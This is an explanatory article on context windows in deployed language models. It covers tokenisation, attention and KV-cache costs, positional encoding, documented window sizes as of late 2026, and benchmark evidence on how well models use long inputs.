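# Context window limits in deployed language models: grounding, instruction-following and safety

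## What a context window is and why it is limited

A context window is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a language model can take into account at one time, usually including the text it writes. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, continues a sequence of tokens by computing a probability for every token that could come next, picking one, appending it and repeating the process. Everything particular to a conversation, including the operator's rules, the user's questions, the attached files and the model's earlier answers, reaches the model as one sequence that must fit within the window. In late 2026 the limit for most leading models is about a million tokens, or several novels' worth of English.

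That is enough for most chats. But companies now give models whole case files, large codebases and jobs that run for hours, and these do overflow the window. A model cannot answer from page 900 of a file if it never received that page. And if a user wrote "delete nothing until I confirm" at the start of a long job, and the software later cut the start of the conversation to make room, the model continues without that instruction in its context.

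### Tokens

Each developer chooses a vocabulary, the full list of tokens that its model can handle, and a program called a tokeniser cuts all incoming text into those tokens. A short common word such as "cat" is one token, while a long word splits into several. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates one token in its Gemini models with about four characters, and 100 tokens with 60 to 80 English words. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, estimates that 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages.

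The same text takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Developers usually build a token vocabulary from the character sequences that appear most often in a large sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words get their own tokens, while words in less common languages or scripts break into many small pieces. A contract in Burmese may therefore fill much more of the context window than its English translation.

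Tokenisers also change between models. *Claude Context Window*, a guide from the software vendor Fast.io, estimates that the same English text takes roughly 30% more tokens in Claude models from Opus 4.7 onward than in earlier ones. If this third-party estimate is right, a million tokens on the newer models hold about as much English as 770,000 did on the older ones.

### What goes into the window

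The user's messages may be a small part of what the window holds. According to *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the window also holds the system prompt (the instructions that the developer or operator places ahead of the user's messages), the definitions of tools that the model may call, such as a web search, and every other message, tool result, image and document. The answer in progress counts too, as does the hidden reasoning that many current models write before they answer. Newer Claude models keep the reasoning from earlier turns in the window by default. For older models, Anthropic's servers remove it, which frees some room.

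All this accumulates because the model retains nothing from one turn to the next. With each new message, the harness (the software that assembles the model's prompt, runs its tools and manages its history) resends the whole conversation with the new message at the end, so the prompt at turn 50 includes the tokens from turns 1 to 49.

The context window is separate from the knowledge in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that the developer adjusts in training. The weights stay fixed while the model is in use. They let a model name the capital of France when the prompt doesn't mention France, but they are no help with a private document or last week's news. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for its flagship model, lists a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, so information about later events has to be in the context window.

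External memory is an ordinary database separate from the model. One example is Memory Bank, listed in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), which extracts facts from sessions and stores them. Developers can inspect the facts, edit them or set them to expire. A stored fact can affect an answer only after software fetches it and places it in the prompt, a step called retrieval. It then takes up tokens like everything else in the prompt.

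### How attention works

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. One part of each layer processes every token separately, and another part, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. Through attention, the vector for "it" at the end of a sentence can pick up features of the noun that "it" stands for.

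For every token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. To update the token at position *t*, the model multiplies its query with the key of each token up to that point, which yields one score per token. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

$$o_t = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_t K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V$$

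Here $q_t$ is the query, $K$ and $V$ are the stacked keys and values of all tokens so far, and $d$ is the number of entries in each key. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads, and each head computes its own queries. Three features of this procedure limit the window: the number of comparisons, the memory needed for the keys and values, and the way the model represents token order.

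### The number of comparisons

The model compares each token's query with the key of every token up to and including itself, so a prompt of *n* tokens involves about n²/2 comparisons in each head. That is about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 tokens and 50 million for 10,000, so a prompt ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many. Meta's openly available Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so it makes each comparison 5,120 times.

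Ten times the text can take less than a hundred times the computation, because the parts of the network outside attention do a fixed amount of work per token. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives the operation counts needed to compare attention with the rest. For a new token with *s* tokens before it, each attention head performs 4 × *s* × *d* operations, and the rest of the model performs about two per weight. For Llama 3 70B, with *d* at 128, that comes to 2.6 million × *s* operations for attention and 140 billion for the rest. The two are equal when *s* is about 53,000. When the model processes a whole prompt, the average token has only half the prompt before it, so the two are equal for a prompt of roughly 107,000 tokens. Doubling a prompt roughly doubles the work well below that length and nearly quadruples it well above, as with a million-token prompt.

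### The memory for keys and values

To write its next token, the model needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. These no longer change, so the serving software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them each time. *KV-CAR* (2025) explains that, with this cache, the work for each new token grows linearly with the length of the text rather than quadratically. However, the cache takes up more memory with every token, whether the user or the model wrote it.

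The size of the cache follows from the design of the model:

bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, a head dimension of 128, and 8 KV heads, which are the heads that have their own keys and values. It stores each number in 16 bits, or two bytes. Each token needs both a key and a value, which accounts for the first 2 in the calculation, so one token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 kB. The same token would take around four bytes in a text file.

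At 128,000 tokens the cache reaches 42 GB, and at a million tokens 328 GB. (*Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) gives 42.9 GB for a model of the same dimensions, only because its "128K" is 131,072 tokens.) An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 GB of memory. By Singh's figures, a single conversation of about 244,000 tokens would fill one, and the model's weights need another 140 GB.

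All of this is for one user. A provider can serve many people from a single copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache. *MosaicKV* (2026) calculates that for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, eight simultaneous requests of 128,000 tokens need 128 GB of cache, eight times as much memory as the weights. In an example from *VeriCache* (2026), one 80 GB chip can run about 50 requests of 2,000 tokens at the same time, but only one request of 100,000 tokens.

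The cache also slows the model down, because the chip has to read the whole cache to produce each token. *MosaicKV* reports that attention took up 84.7% of the time between output tokens at 128,000 tokens of context, and 97.9% at a million. Most of that time is spent moving data. Singh calculates that a chip serving one user at a time leaves almost all of its arithmetic capacity idle while it waits for memory.

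### Position

The attention formula does not account for token order. If two earlier tokens swap places, each keeping its own key and value, the weighted average stays the same. A model needs word order to distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", so developers add position information separately. The usual methods for doing this are reliable only near the lengths used in training.

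The most common method for encoding token positions is rotary position embedding. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares a query with a key, the result depends on the difference between their angles, and therefore on the distance between the two tokens. The pairs rotate at different speeds, so the fast ones capture short distances and the very slow ones capture long distances.

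In a widely used configuration, each head has 128 numbers and the base frequency setting is 10,000. The slowest pair of numbers then turns by about 0.0066 degrees per token, so the angles of any two tokens in a 4,096-token training text differ by at most about 27 degrees. If the trained model is given 32,768 tokens, the difference can reach about 217 degrees. Training never adjusted the weights for differences that large, so output quality can collapse.

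Developers can work around this by compressing the positions, so that a text eight times as long covers the old range of angles, and then training the model further on long texts so that it adapts to the finer spacing. But good long texts are scarcer than short ones, and training on them requires the extra comparisons and memory that any long text does. The size of a window is therefore partly a commercial decision. A developer could usually let a model accept more tokens, but it would cost more and the developer would be less sure of the results.

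### How developers lower the cost

Windows of a million tokens exist because developers have greatly reduced the memory each token needs. One method is to group query heads so that they share keys and values. In Llama 3 70B, 64 query heads share 8 sets, so each token takes 328 kB instead of the 2.6 MB it would take if every head had its own. Llama 2 13B, an older and far smaller model without this sharing, needs 0.82 MB per token by Singh's count. DeepSeek-V2 compresses the keys and values of each layer into one short vector, which reduces the figure to about 69 kB. With either method, the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text, but more slowly.

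Sparse attention instead reduces the number of comparisons. According to the primer *Gemma 4*, some layers in Google's open model Gemma 4 let each token attend only to tokens within a fixed distance *w*, so the number of comparisons grows with n × w rather than n². Other layers keep full attention, because otherwise information from distant text could reach a token only by passing through many layers.

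Some systems go further and discard the cached keys and values that seem least useful. Singh warns that this is irreversible, and that performance drops suddenly on tasks whose answer may be anywhere in the text. Discarding them also makes the window harder to define, because a token can still count toward the limit and be billed after the system has deleted some of the cached data the model needs to use it.

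Prefix caching carries no such risk, because it doesn't change the output. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt or a shared manual, and the provider can compute the keys and values for that text once and reuse them. Cached text still takes up as much of the window as uncached text. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra but $1 per million for tokens already in the cache. It doubles both rates once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, so an uncached prompt of 800,000 tokens costs $16, not counting output. Anthropic bills long prompts at its standard rates on nearly all of its million-token models.

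### How large windows have become

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had a window of 2,048 tokens, about five pages. GPT-4 Turbo reached 128,000 within four years. Google then passed its competitors with Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose two-million-token window could hold up to 19 hours of audio in one request, according to Google Cloud's *Long context*. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 Thinking a million tokens in 2026, according to 9to5Mac's history of the GPT-5 series. That is nearly 500 times the size of GPT-3's window, and under full attention, processing a full window takes almost 240,000 times as many comparisons.

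Since Gemini 1.5 Pro, frontier models have settled at context windows of around a million tokens, and some developers have reduced theirs. AWS's *Grok 4.6*, a page for Amazon's cloud customers, lists a window of 500,000 tokens for xAI's Grok 4.6. The consumer guide AI Toolbox (2026) gives the same figure for the newer Grok 4.7 and a million for the older Grok 4.3. The costs described above are a plausible reason for the reduction, though xAI may have had others.

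These are the documented sizes as of late November 2026. The sizes for Meta, DeepSeek and xAI come from the cloud companies that host the models.

| Models | Window (tokens) | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | 1,000,000 | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen, Neon | 1,048,576 | Google Cloud |
| Meta Muse Wonder, Muse Ember, Muse Spark 1.3 | 1,000,000 | Google Cloud |
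| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | up to 1,000,000 | Google Cloud |
| Grok 4.6 | 500,000 | AWS |

The advertised size of a context window includes room for output as well as input. OpenAI caps GPT-6 Astra's input at 922,000 tokens and its output at 128,000, which add up to the advertised 1,050,000. Google sets a single limit for input and output combined, and counts reasoning and tool calls as output.

A model's documented context window size does not guarantee good performance at that length. In its guide, Google Cloud says developers should now start by simply putting everything into the window, but Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows. A model's effective context length is the amount of context it can handle while still doing a given task at a given level, and it may be well short of the documented size.

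### A worked budget

Suppose an operator runs an agent, a model that works in a loop and calls tools over many steps, with a window of exactly a million tokens. The system prompt takes 20,000 and the tool definitions 30,000. The operator also sets aside 128,000 for reasoning and output, the most that a current Claude model can generate in one request. What remains is

1,000,000 − 20,000 − 30,000 − 128,000 = 822,000 tokens

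for documents, history and the results of tool calls. At Google's rate of conversion that is between 490,000 and 660,000 English words, or around 2,000 pages by Anthropic's.

If each of an agent's tool calls and its result add 5,000 tokens, 164 calls fill the remaining space, even with no documents loaded. On a window of 200,000 tokens, the same deductions would leave 22,000, enough for four such calls. Operators therefore try to trim the fixed part. Anthropic, for example, offers a tool search that lets the model load only the tool definitions it needs, and a way to count a prompt's tokens before sending it.

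### What happens at the limit

Once the material no longer fits, the outcome depends on the software around the model. The simplest response is to refuse the request, as Anthropic's servers do when the input alone exceeds the window, returning the error "prompt is too long". If the input fits but the answer reaches the limit, newer Claude models stop generating, and the response includes a code that gives the reason. The actual limit may also be lower than the documented one. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini-robotics-er-1.6-preview input token limit doesn't match documentation*, a user of a Gemini model for robotics reported rejections above 131,072 tokens, an eighth of the documented 1,048,576. This is one user's report, but it includes the server's error message.

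Long-running agents have to keep working when the context window fills, so their harnesses tend to rely on compaction, which replaces earlier history with a shorter version, usually a summary. Anthropic recommends compaction as the main strategy for long conversations and can trigger it automatically when the token count reaches a threshold.

The software may instead drop the oldest messages without warning. Anthropic mentions that chat interfaces such as claude.ai can manage the window on a "first in, first out" basis. The full conversation may still be on the user's screen when the model receives only the later part, and people tend to put their instructions in the earlier part. Android Authority relayed a complaint from a user on X who claimed that the Gemini app lost track of a chat after about 16,000 tokens, or 25 to 30 messages, despite an advertised window of a million tokens. The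 claim is unconfirmed and would be hard to confirm from outside, because a model that no longer has an instruction in its window can give exactly the same answer as one that has the instruction but fails to follow it.

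## How much of a long input a model can use

How much of its context window a model can use well depends on the task. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B finds a stated fact in 128,000 tokens of text almost every time, but it scores 43% when it has to trace links through a network in prompts of the same length.

### Effective context length

To make effective context length exact, let $s(\ell)$ be a model's score on a given task at input length $\ell$, and let $\theta$ be the threshold, the lowest acceptable score. The effective length is then the greatest tested length up to which the score never drops below $\theta$:

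$$L_{\text{eff}} = \max\{\ell : s(\ell') \ge \theta \ \text{for every tested length}\ \ell' \le \ell\}$$

Anyone quoting an effective length therefore has to name both the task and the threshold. The scores below are for Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B and come from *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026). K stands for a thousand tokens.

| Task (score in %) | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
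|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of a stated fact | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| GraphWalks | 75.1 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 42.7 |
| MRCR, four needles | 91.1 | 73.8 | 71.7 | 64.7 | 62.8 |

In GraphWalks, the prompt lists the links in a network, and the model has to name the points that link to a given point or lie a few steps away from it. In MRCR, the model has to reproduce one particular answer from a long conversation that contains several similar ones.

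With a threshold of 70%, Gemma's effective length is at least 128K for recall, 64K for GraphWalks and 32K for MRCR. The MRCR figure falls to 8K at a threshold of 75% and rises to at least 128K at 60%.

The ranking of models can also reverse between benchmarks. Kimi Linear, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, still scores 81.5% on MRCR at 128K, well ahead of Gemma. But it never reaches 70% on GraphWalks, even at 8K, so it has no effective length there at that threshold.

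Norman Paulsen's *Context Is What You Need* (2025) reported that a few leading models failed with as few as 100 tokens in the prompt, and that most got much worse by 1,000. This can't be true of long inputs in general. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scores 97% on recall at 64K tokens in the *LEAPS* data, and Paulsen found that the limit varied with the type of problem. If a model fails a task at 100 tokens, the most likely explanation is that it can't do the task and that the length of the prompt matters little.

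One way to isolate the effect of length is to set the threshold at a fraction of the model's own score on short inputs, such as 90%. By that measure, Kimi Linear has an effective length of 16K on GraphWalks.

### Recall, state tracking and pattern learning

Yen and colleagues distinguish three things that a model may have to do with a long input.

Recall is the simplest task. The answer appears somewhere in the text and the model has to find it, as when a user asks for the notice period in a contract.

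In state tracking, the text gives a starting state and a series of changes, and the model has to compute where things end up. A coding agent does this when it works out what a file contains after 200 edits. If the starting state is $q_0$ and the changes are $m_1$ to $m_T$, the model needs

$$q_T = m_T(\dots m_2(m_1(q_0)))$$

The final state appears nowhere in the text. It needn't be any larger after 10,000 changes than after ten, but the model has to follow more changes in sequence, and missing one can make the result wrong.

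Pattern learning means inferring a tendency from many observations and applying it to a new case. For example, an assistant that has seen a thousand of a user's decisions might predict the next one. A longer input should help with this task because it contains more evidence.

A good score on one of these abilities is weak evidence about the other two. Most published claims about long context windows are based on recall tests.

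### From needle tests to RULER

In the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt popularised in 2023, the tester hides one out-of-place sentence in a long text and asks the model about it, then repeats this with different text lengths and with the sentence at different depths. The model needs only that sentence to answer, so even a perfect score is little evidence of how well it handles tasks that need the whole text.

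How well a model uses information depends a lot on where that information appears in the input. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question with 10 to 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy was highest when it was near the start or the end. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 76% of questions correctly when the right passage came first and about 54% when it was in the middle. With no passages at all, it answered 56% correctly, slightly better than when the right passage was in the middle.

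RULER, which Hsieh and colleagues at Nvidia published in 2024, added harder tasks, such as following a chain of variable assignments or finding the most frequent words in a text. It also made models easier to compare by defining effective length as the longest input at which a model scored above 85.6%, the score that the older Llama 2 7B achieved at 4K. All 17 models tested had advertised windows of at least 32K, but only about half passed this threshold at 32K. GPT-4 had a window of 128K and an effective length of 64K.

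Chroma, a company that makes a search database, tested 18 models for its report *Context Rot* (2025). The models became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks such as copying a list of repeated words. Their performance fell faster when the question shared little wording with the passage that answered it, or when the text contained distractors, which are passages that resemble the right one but don't answer the question.

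The older recall tests are now largely too easy for the leading models. Yen and colleagues tested five commercial models at 512K on recall tasks taken partly from RULER, and the models scored close to the maximum. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced RULER's counting tasks because the best models no longer differed on them.

### The eight-needle test

MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) is a harder recall test that developers still report. The prompt is a long artificial conversation in which a user repeatedly asks for short pieces of writing. In the eight-needle version, eight of the requests are identical, for example for a poem about rivers, and each is followed by a different poem. At the end, the model has to reproduce one of the eight poems, such as the third. The poems share a topic and a form, so the model has to keep track of their order as well as match words.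 A model that found all eight but didn't know their order would choose the right one an eighth of the time.

In September 2026, OpenAI published these scores for its own models:

| Input length | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 256K to 512K | 100.0% | 91.5% |
| 512K to 1M | 96.3% | 73.8% |

Near the end of their context windows, Sol fell 26 points short of a perfect score, and Astra, released a couple of months later, fell less than four points short. If these figures hold up, models can now find information in an input of a million tokens.

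These scores come from the developer, though. OpenAI took the best score at any level of reasoning effort and ran the tests in its research environment or through its developer interface, which may behave slightly differently from ChatGPT. It gave no scores for Claude or Gemini. *LEAPS* and *ATLAS*, the broadest independent tests discussed here, don't include Astra.

*ATLAS* contains independent eight-needle results for older models, and they are much worse. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85% on inputs from 8K to 128K, but only 50% on the full range from 8K to 1M. Both averages weight each range of lengths by the number of tokens it spans. Lengths up to 128K make up 12% of the full range, so Gemini must have averaged about 45% between 128K and 1M. Huang and colleagues accept only exact matches, whereas the grader in OpenAI's original release of the test gives partial credit for overlapping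 text, so their scores aren't comparable.

### What happens when recall isn't enough

*LEAPS* has six tasks for state tracking and six for pattern learning. Several have a naive baseline, the score someone could get by guessing sensibly without really reading the input.

| Task | What the model has to do | Naive baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Cup swapping | Say which cups hold three balls after many swaps | Pick cups at random |
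| Coins | Count the coins in three piles after additions, removals and swaps | Repeat the starting counts |
| Order book | Work out how many shares a new order would trade, and at what price | Repeat the order's own quantity and price |
| Code tracking | Reproduce three to five lines of a file after many edits | Repeat the original lines, which always scores zero |
| Chess | Predict a top player's move in a position that is new to that player | Pick a legal move at random |
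| Market data | Choose one of five ranges for the next price movement | Always choose the middle range |

The five commercial models were GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. At 512K they often did no better than the naive baselines on the first three tasks, and sometimes worse. On the forecasting tasks, many barely beat the baselines. The other 25 models were open and included members of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Yen and colleagues tested them only up to 128K. The best of these scored above 90% on recall at that length but still did about as badly as the baselines on many *LEAPS* tasks.

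The decline with length is easiest to see in standardised scores. A score of 1 in the next table means one standard deviation above the average across all 30 models and all lengths from 8K to 128K.

| Model | State tracking, 8K | State tracking, 128K | Pattern learning, 8K | Pattern learning, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.97 | 1.09 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
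| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.92 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 1.17 |
| Naive baseline | −0.16 | −0.40 | 0.13 | −0.04 |

The five models score nearly the same on state tracking at 8K, but at 128K their scores are far apart and all lower, though still above the baseline. Pattern learning holds up better, and Terra improves. But the 128K prompts contain sixteen times as much text to learn from, so a steady score is a poor result.

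The largest drop in any model's score from 8K to 128K tokens was about 80% of its score at 8K. Part of the decline among the open models came from exceeding the context window rather than from weak state tracking. For some of them, a 128K prompt plus the room needed for reasoning and an answer didn't fit, which led to scores near zero. Qwen3 8B fell from 97% to zero even on plain recall.

The testers told the models not to use code on the state-tracking tasks, such as those with cups and coins, because they wanted to measure what the models could do unaided. In practice, an agent with a code tool could write a short program to follow the cups without error. Yen and colleagues reply that many real tasks are too loosely structured for that. This seems fair for a negotiation or a medical history, where no program can simply read off each change, but it is less convincing for an order book. The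 commercial models were also tested on only 50 questions per task, so a score near 50% on a task with right-or-wrong answers has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

The cup game has 100 tables, and the question concerns only one of them, so about 99 in 100 swaps don't matter. A sensible method would pick out the swaps at that table and ignore the rest. One Qwen 3.5 model failed because it wrote out the swaps one by one and ran out of room for its answer at swap 817. On the market data, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B failed because it inferred from two examples that the answer was always the last number in the list, and ignored the remaining examples.

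Giving the models more tokens for reasoning helped only up to a point. Some scores rose when the testers raised the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, but raising it to 32,000 brought little further improvement. Several reasoning models even did worse than the base models they were built from, which answer without reasoning first.

### Scores up to a million tokens

*ATLAS* covers a wider range of tasks, with inputs of up to 1M tokens. Huang and colleagues tested 26 models, the newest of which include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They sort the tasks into two main groups. The foundational tasks are artificial tests of retrieval, aggregation and reasoning, including MRCR and GraphWalks. The applied tasks involve answering questions from documents, learning from labelled examples, understanding code and remembering long conversations.

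| Model | Foundational, to 128K | Foundational, to 1M | Applied, to 128K | Applied, to 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 77.2 | 72.9 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4 | 78.6 | 65.7 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4 | 66.3 | 75.0 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 | 58.7 | 64.3 | 48.2 |

The first column would suggest that these four models are about equally good. The second puts 20 points between the best and the worst.

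However, some of that gap reflects the size of a model's window rather than how well the model uses it. When an input was too long for a model, the testers cut out the middle and sent the rest. GPT-5.2 had a window of 400,000 tokens, so the longest inputs reached it with much of the material missing. Claude Opus 4.5, with a window of 200,000 tokens, also received shortened inputs at 256K, where its overall score was 54, down from 66 at 128K. The first three models in the table all had windows of about a million tokens, so their declines are better evidence that models neglect some of the material they receive.

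Cutting out the middle also hurts some tasks far more than others. A model can't find the answer to a question if the only passage containing it was removed, but it can still learn from the remaining labelled examples if a few thousand out of many were removed. This may explain why GLM-5, with a window of about 200,000 tokens, lost 81% of its score on document questions when the range grew from 128K to 1M, but lost nothing on learning from examples.

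But Gemini 3.1 Pro shows a similar split, and that explanation doesn't apply to it. Over the full range, it averaged 98% on learning from examples and only 50% on the eight-needle test. The 98% seems to contradict *LEAPS*, where models gained little from additional observations, but the tasks are quite different. In *ATLAS*, the model sorts texts into categories, and the prompt contains clear examples of each category. In *LEAPS*, it has to infer something like a chess player's style or how one market movement predicts another, and no single example is enough to do that.

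Buyers can't learn much from a single ranking, because a model's rank varies with the type of task. At 128K, Kimi K2.6 came 18th on the foundational tasks and 6th on the applied ones, while GPT-5.2 came 3rd on the foundational tasks and 12th on the applied ones. Across the 26 models, the rank correlation between retrieval and code understanding was only 0.07, so a company that wants an assistant for a large codebase would learn almost nothing from the MRCR scores that developers often publish.

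The headline score in *ATLAS* also understates the decline. It combines the two groups above with a third group of tasks, which the testers ran only at their original lengths. The third group's score is the same whether the range ends at 128K or at 1M, so including it makes the headline score fall less.

### Near-copies

In July 2026, two Nvidia researchers used simple puzzles to test how models handle a long text full of near matches. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, gave models a list of about 26,000 random strings of letters, 128K in total, and asked them to find the one place where five strings in a row were in alphabetical order. They then made the puzzle harder by adding eight near-copies, each a sorted run of five with two neighbours in the middle swapped.

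| Puzzle (% correct, high reasoning effort) | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the sorted run of five | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| With eight near-copies scattered through the list | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| With the eight near-copies placed near the target | 98 | 70 | 64 |
| Find the longest sorted run, length not given | 23 | 12 | 2 |

Scores fall sharply when the input contains eight near-copies, though these make up only 40 of its 26,000 words. The scores recover completely when the near-copies sit close to the right answer. Jain and Velingker suspect that the cluster stands out from its surroundings, so the model can go straight to that region and compare the candidates there. In the last row, the answer is the same kind of run as in the first row, but the model has to rule out every alternative instead of stopping at the first success.

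There are two reasons to discount these results. First, the models could write at most 16,000 tokens per answer, including their reasoning, and running out of tokens was the main cause of failure. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 solved the basic puzzle 92% of the time instead of 62%. Scores on the harder versions also rose but stayed below those on the basic puzzle. Second, the collapse occurred only with random letters. With words from real documents, up to 365K in length, the scattered near-copies lowered Opus 4.6's score from 61% to 49% and left GPT-5.4's at 36%.

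The researchers also tested three open models, MiniMax 2.7, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.5 397B, which mostly failed even the basic puzzle. They tested six models in total and no newer ones. An agent with a code tool could solve any of the puzzles in a fraction of a second. Still, long working documents contain near-copies. A folder of contracts may include ten drafts of the same clause, and a long coding session will include many versions of the same function.

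### Whether length alone does harm

In most of these tests, longer inputs are also harder because they contain more distractors or more changes to track. To find out whether length alone lowers performance, a tester has to add text while keeping the problem the same.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du and colleagues added filler to short problems in mathematics, coding and question answering, and checked that the models could still retrieve all the relevant text. The five models nevertheless did between 13.9% and 85% worse as the inputs grew, at lengths well within their windows. Performance also fell when the filler was only blank space, and even when the researchers masked the filler so that the models could attend only to the relevant tokens.

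That last result is hard to explain by distraction, since the filler was masked. A plausible cause is position, because the relevant tokens can still lie much further apart than they would in a short prompt, and models are trained less on such distances. The researchers found that it helped somewhat to turn the long task into a short one by having the model recite the relevant passages before solving the problem.

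All five models are now well behind the frontier, and nobody seems to have repeated the masking experiment on a current one. GPT-6 Astra's results on MRCR don't show whether the problem persists, because MRCR only requires the model to find and copy a text, and Du and colleagues found that models did worse at what came after finding it. Pattern learning in *LEAPS* is perhaps the best recent evidence. Most of what the testers add to lengthen those prompts is useful, yet many models still do worse at 128K than at 8K.

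The number of tokens is only a rough measure of how difficult an input is. Jain and Velingker kept their list at 128K tokens but used shorter strings, so it held 60,000 words instead of 26,000. With more than twice as many places to check, GPT-5.4 scored 10% on the basic puzzle, down from 92%.

### Attention dilution

Several mechanisms probably contribute to these failures. The best known is attention dilution, and a toy model with a single attention head is enough to show it. Suppose there are $n$ tokens, of which one is relevant. The head gives the relevant token a score of $a$ and every other token a score of zero. Softmax, the function that turns scores into weights, then gives the relevant token a weight of

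$$w = \frac{e^{a}}{e^{a} + (n-1)}$$

For the relevant token to keep half of the attention, $e^{a}$ has to equal $n-1$, so

$$a = \ln(n-1)$$

If all the irrelevant tokens have the same score, a relevant token must score about 6.9 higher to receive half of an attention head's weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, and 13.8 higher in a text of a million. If its lead stays at 6.9 while the text grows, its weight falls from 50% at 1,000 tokens to 9% at 10,000 and 0.1% at a million. The average that the head passes on then consists almost entirely of irrelevant material.

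The score advantage that the relevant token needs grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, by about 0.7 for every doubling, and a model can learn to produce larger gaps between scores. Real models also have thousands of attention heads, and not all of them need to find the token. The near-perfect recall of frontier models at 512K tokens suggests that developers have mostly solved the problem of dilution by plainly irrelevant text.

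Distractors are harder to deal with, because they get high scores too. Suppose eight near-copies each score just one point below the relevant token. The relevant token then gets at most

$$\frac{1}{1 + 8e^{-1}} \approx 25\%$$

of the attention, even in a prompt that contains nothing else. Making all of the scores larger by the same amount wouldn't help. The model has to widen the gap between the right passage and the near-copies, which means noticing exactly how they differ.

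The toy model fits the collapse that Jain and Velingker observed, but it can't explain the recovery. Its formula doesn't include position, so it predicts that clustered near-copies do as much harm as scattered ones. Real models evidently search in stages, first for a promising region and then within it.

### Long chains of changes

State tracking poses a different problem. A model has a fixed number of layers, each of which can build only on the results of the layers below it, but a cup game can have any number of swaps. In principle, a network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so track many swaps in a few layers, but models don't seem to learn this method reliably in training. The alternative is to write out each step, which is how the Qwen model ran out of room.

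A variation on the coin task supports this account. A model can add up additions and removals in any order, but the order of swaps matters. When Yen and colleagues raised the share of swaps from 10% to 90%, scores on the shorter inputs fell by up to half. At 128K, both versions scored around 60%, below the naive baseline. In the order-book task, reversing the list of events barely changed scores, so the models probably weren't working through the events in order.

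### Training on long texts

Developers often blame weak performance on a lack of training data. Good long documents are scarce, and documents in which page 300 can't be understood without page 2 are even scarcer. If this were the only obstacle, developers could solve it by collecting or generating more of these documents.

In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) argue that more data won't be enough, because training on long inputs changes what a model learns. A model can predict the next word from knowledge in its weights or from information in the prompt. If the prompt usually contains the information, storing it in the weights does less to improve the model's predictions.

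They can prove a weak form of this. Let $\mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$ be the least information about a task that the weights must hold for the expected error to stay below $\rho$, when the model sees $k$ tokens of context. Then for any longer context $m$,

$$\mathcal{I}_m(\rho) \le \mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$$

A model with the longer context could ignore the extra tokens and do whatever the shorter-context model does, so it never needs to store more and may be able to store less. But the proof doesn't show that real training produces models that store less.

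Uzunoglu and colleagues trained small models on 10 billion tokens of books from Project Gutenberg and varied only the size of the training window. Scores on language understanding and general-knowledge questions, both with short prompts, rose until the window reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined. Text prediction peaked with a window of around 8,000 tokens. All four model sizes showed the same pattern.

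They then fine-tuned larger models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on exam questions that each came with eight documents. When more of those documents were relevant to the subject, the models later did better with helpful documents in the prompt and worse without any.

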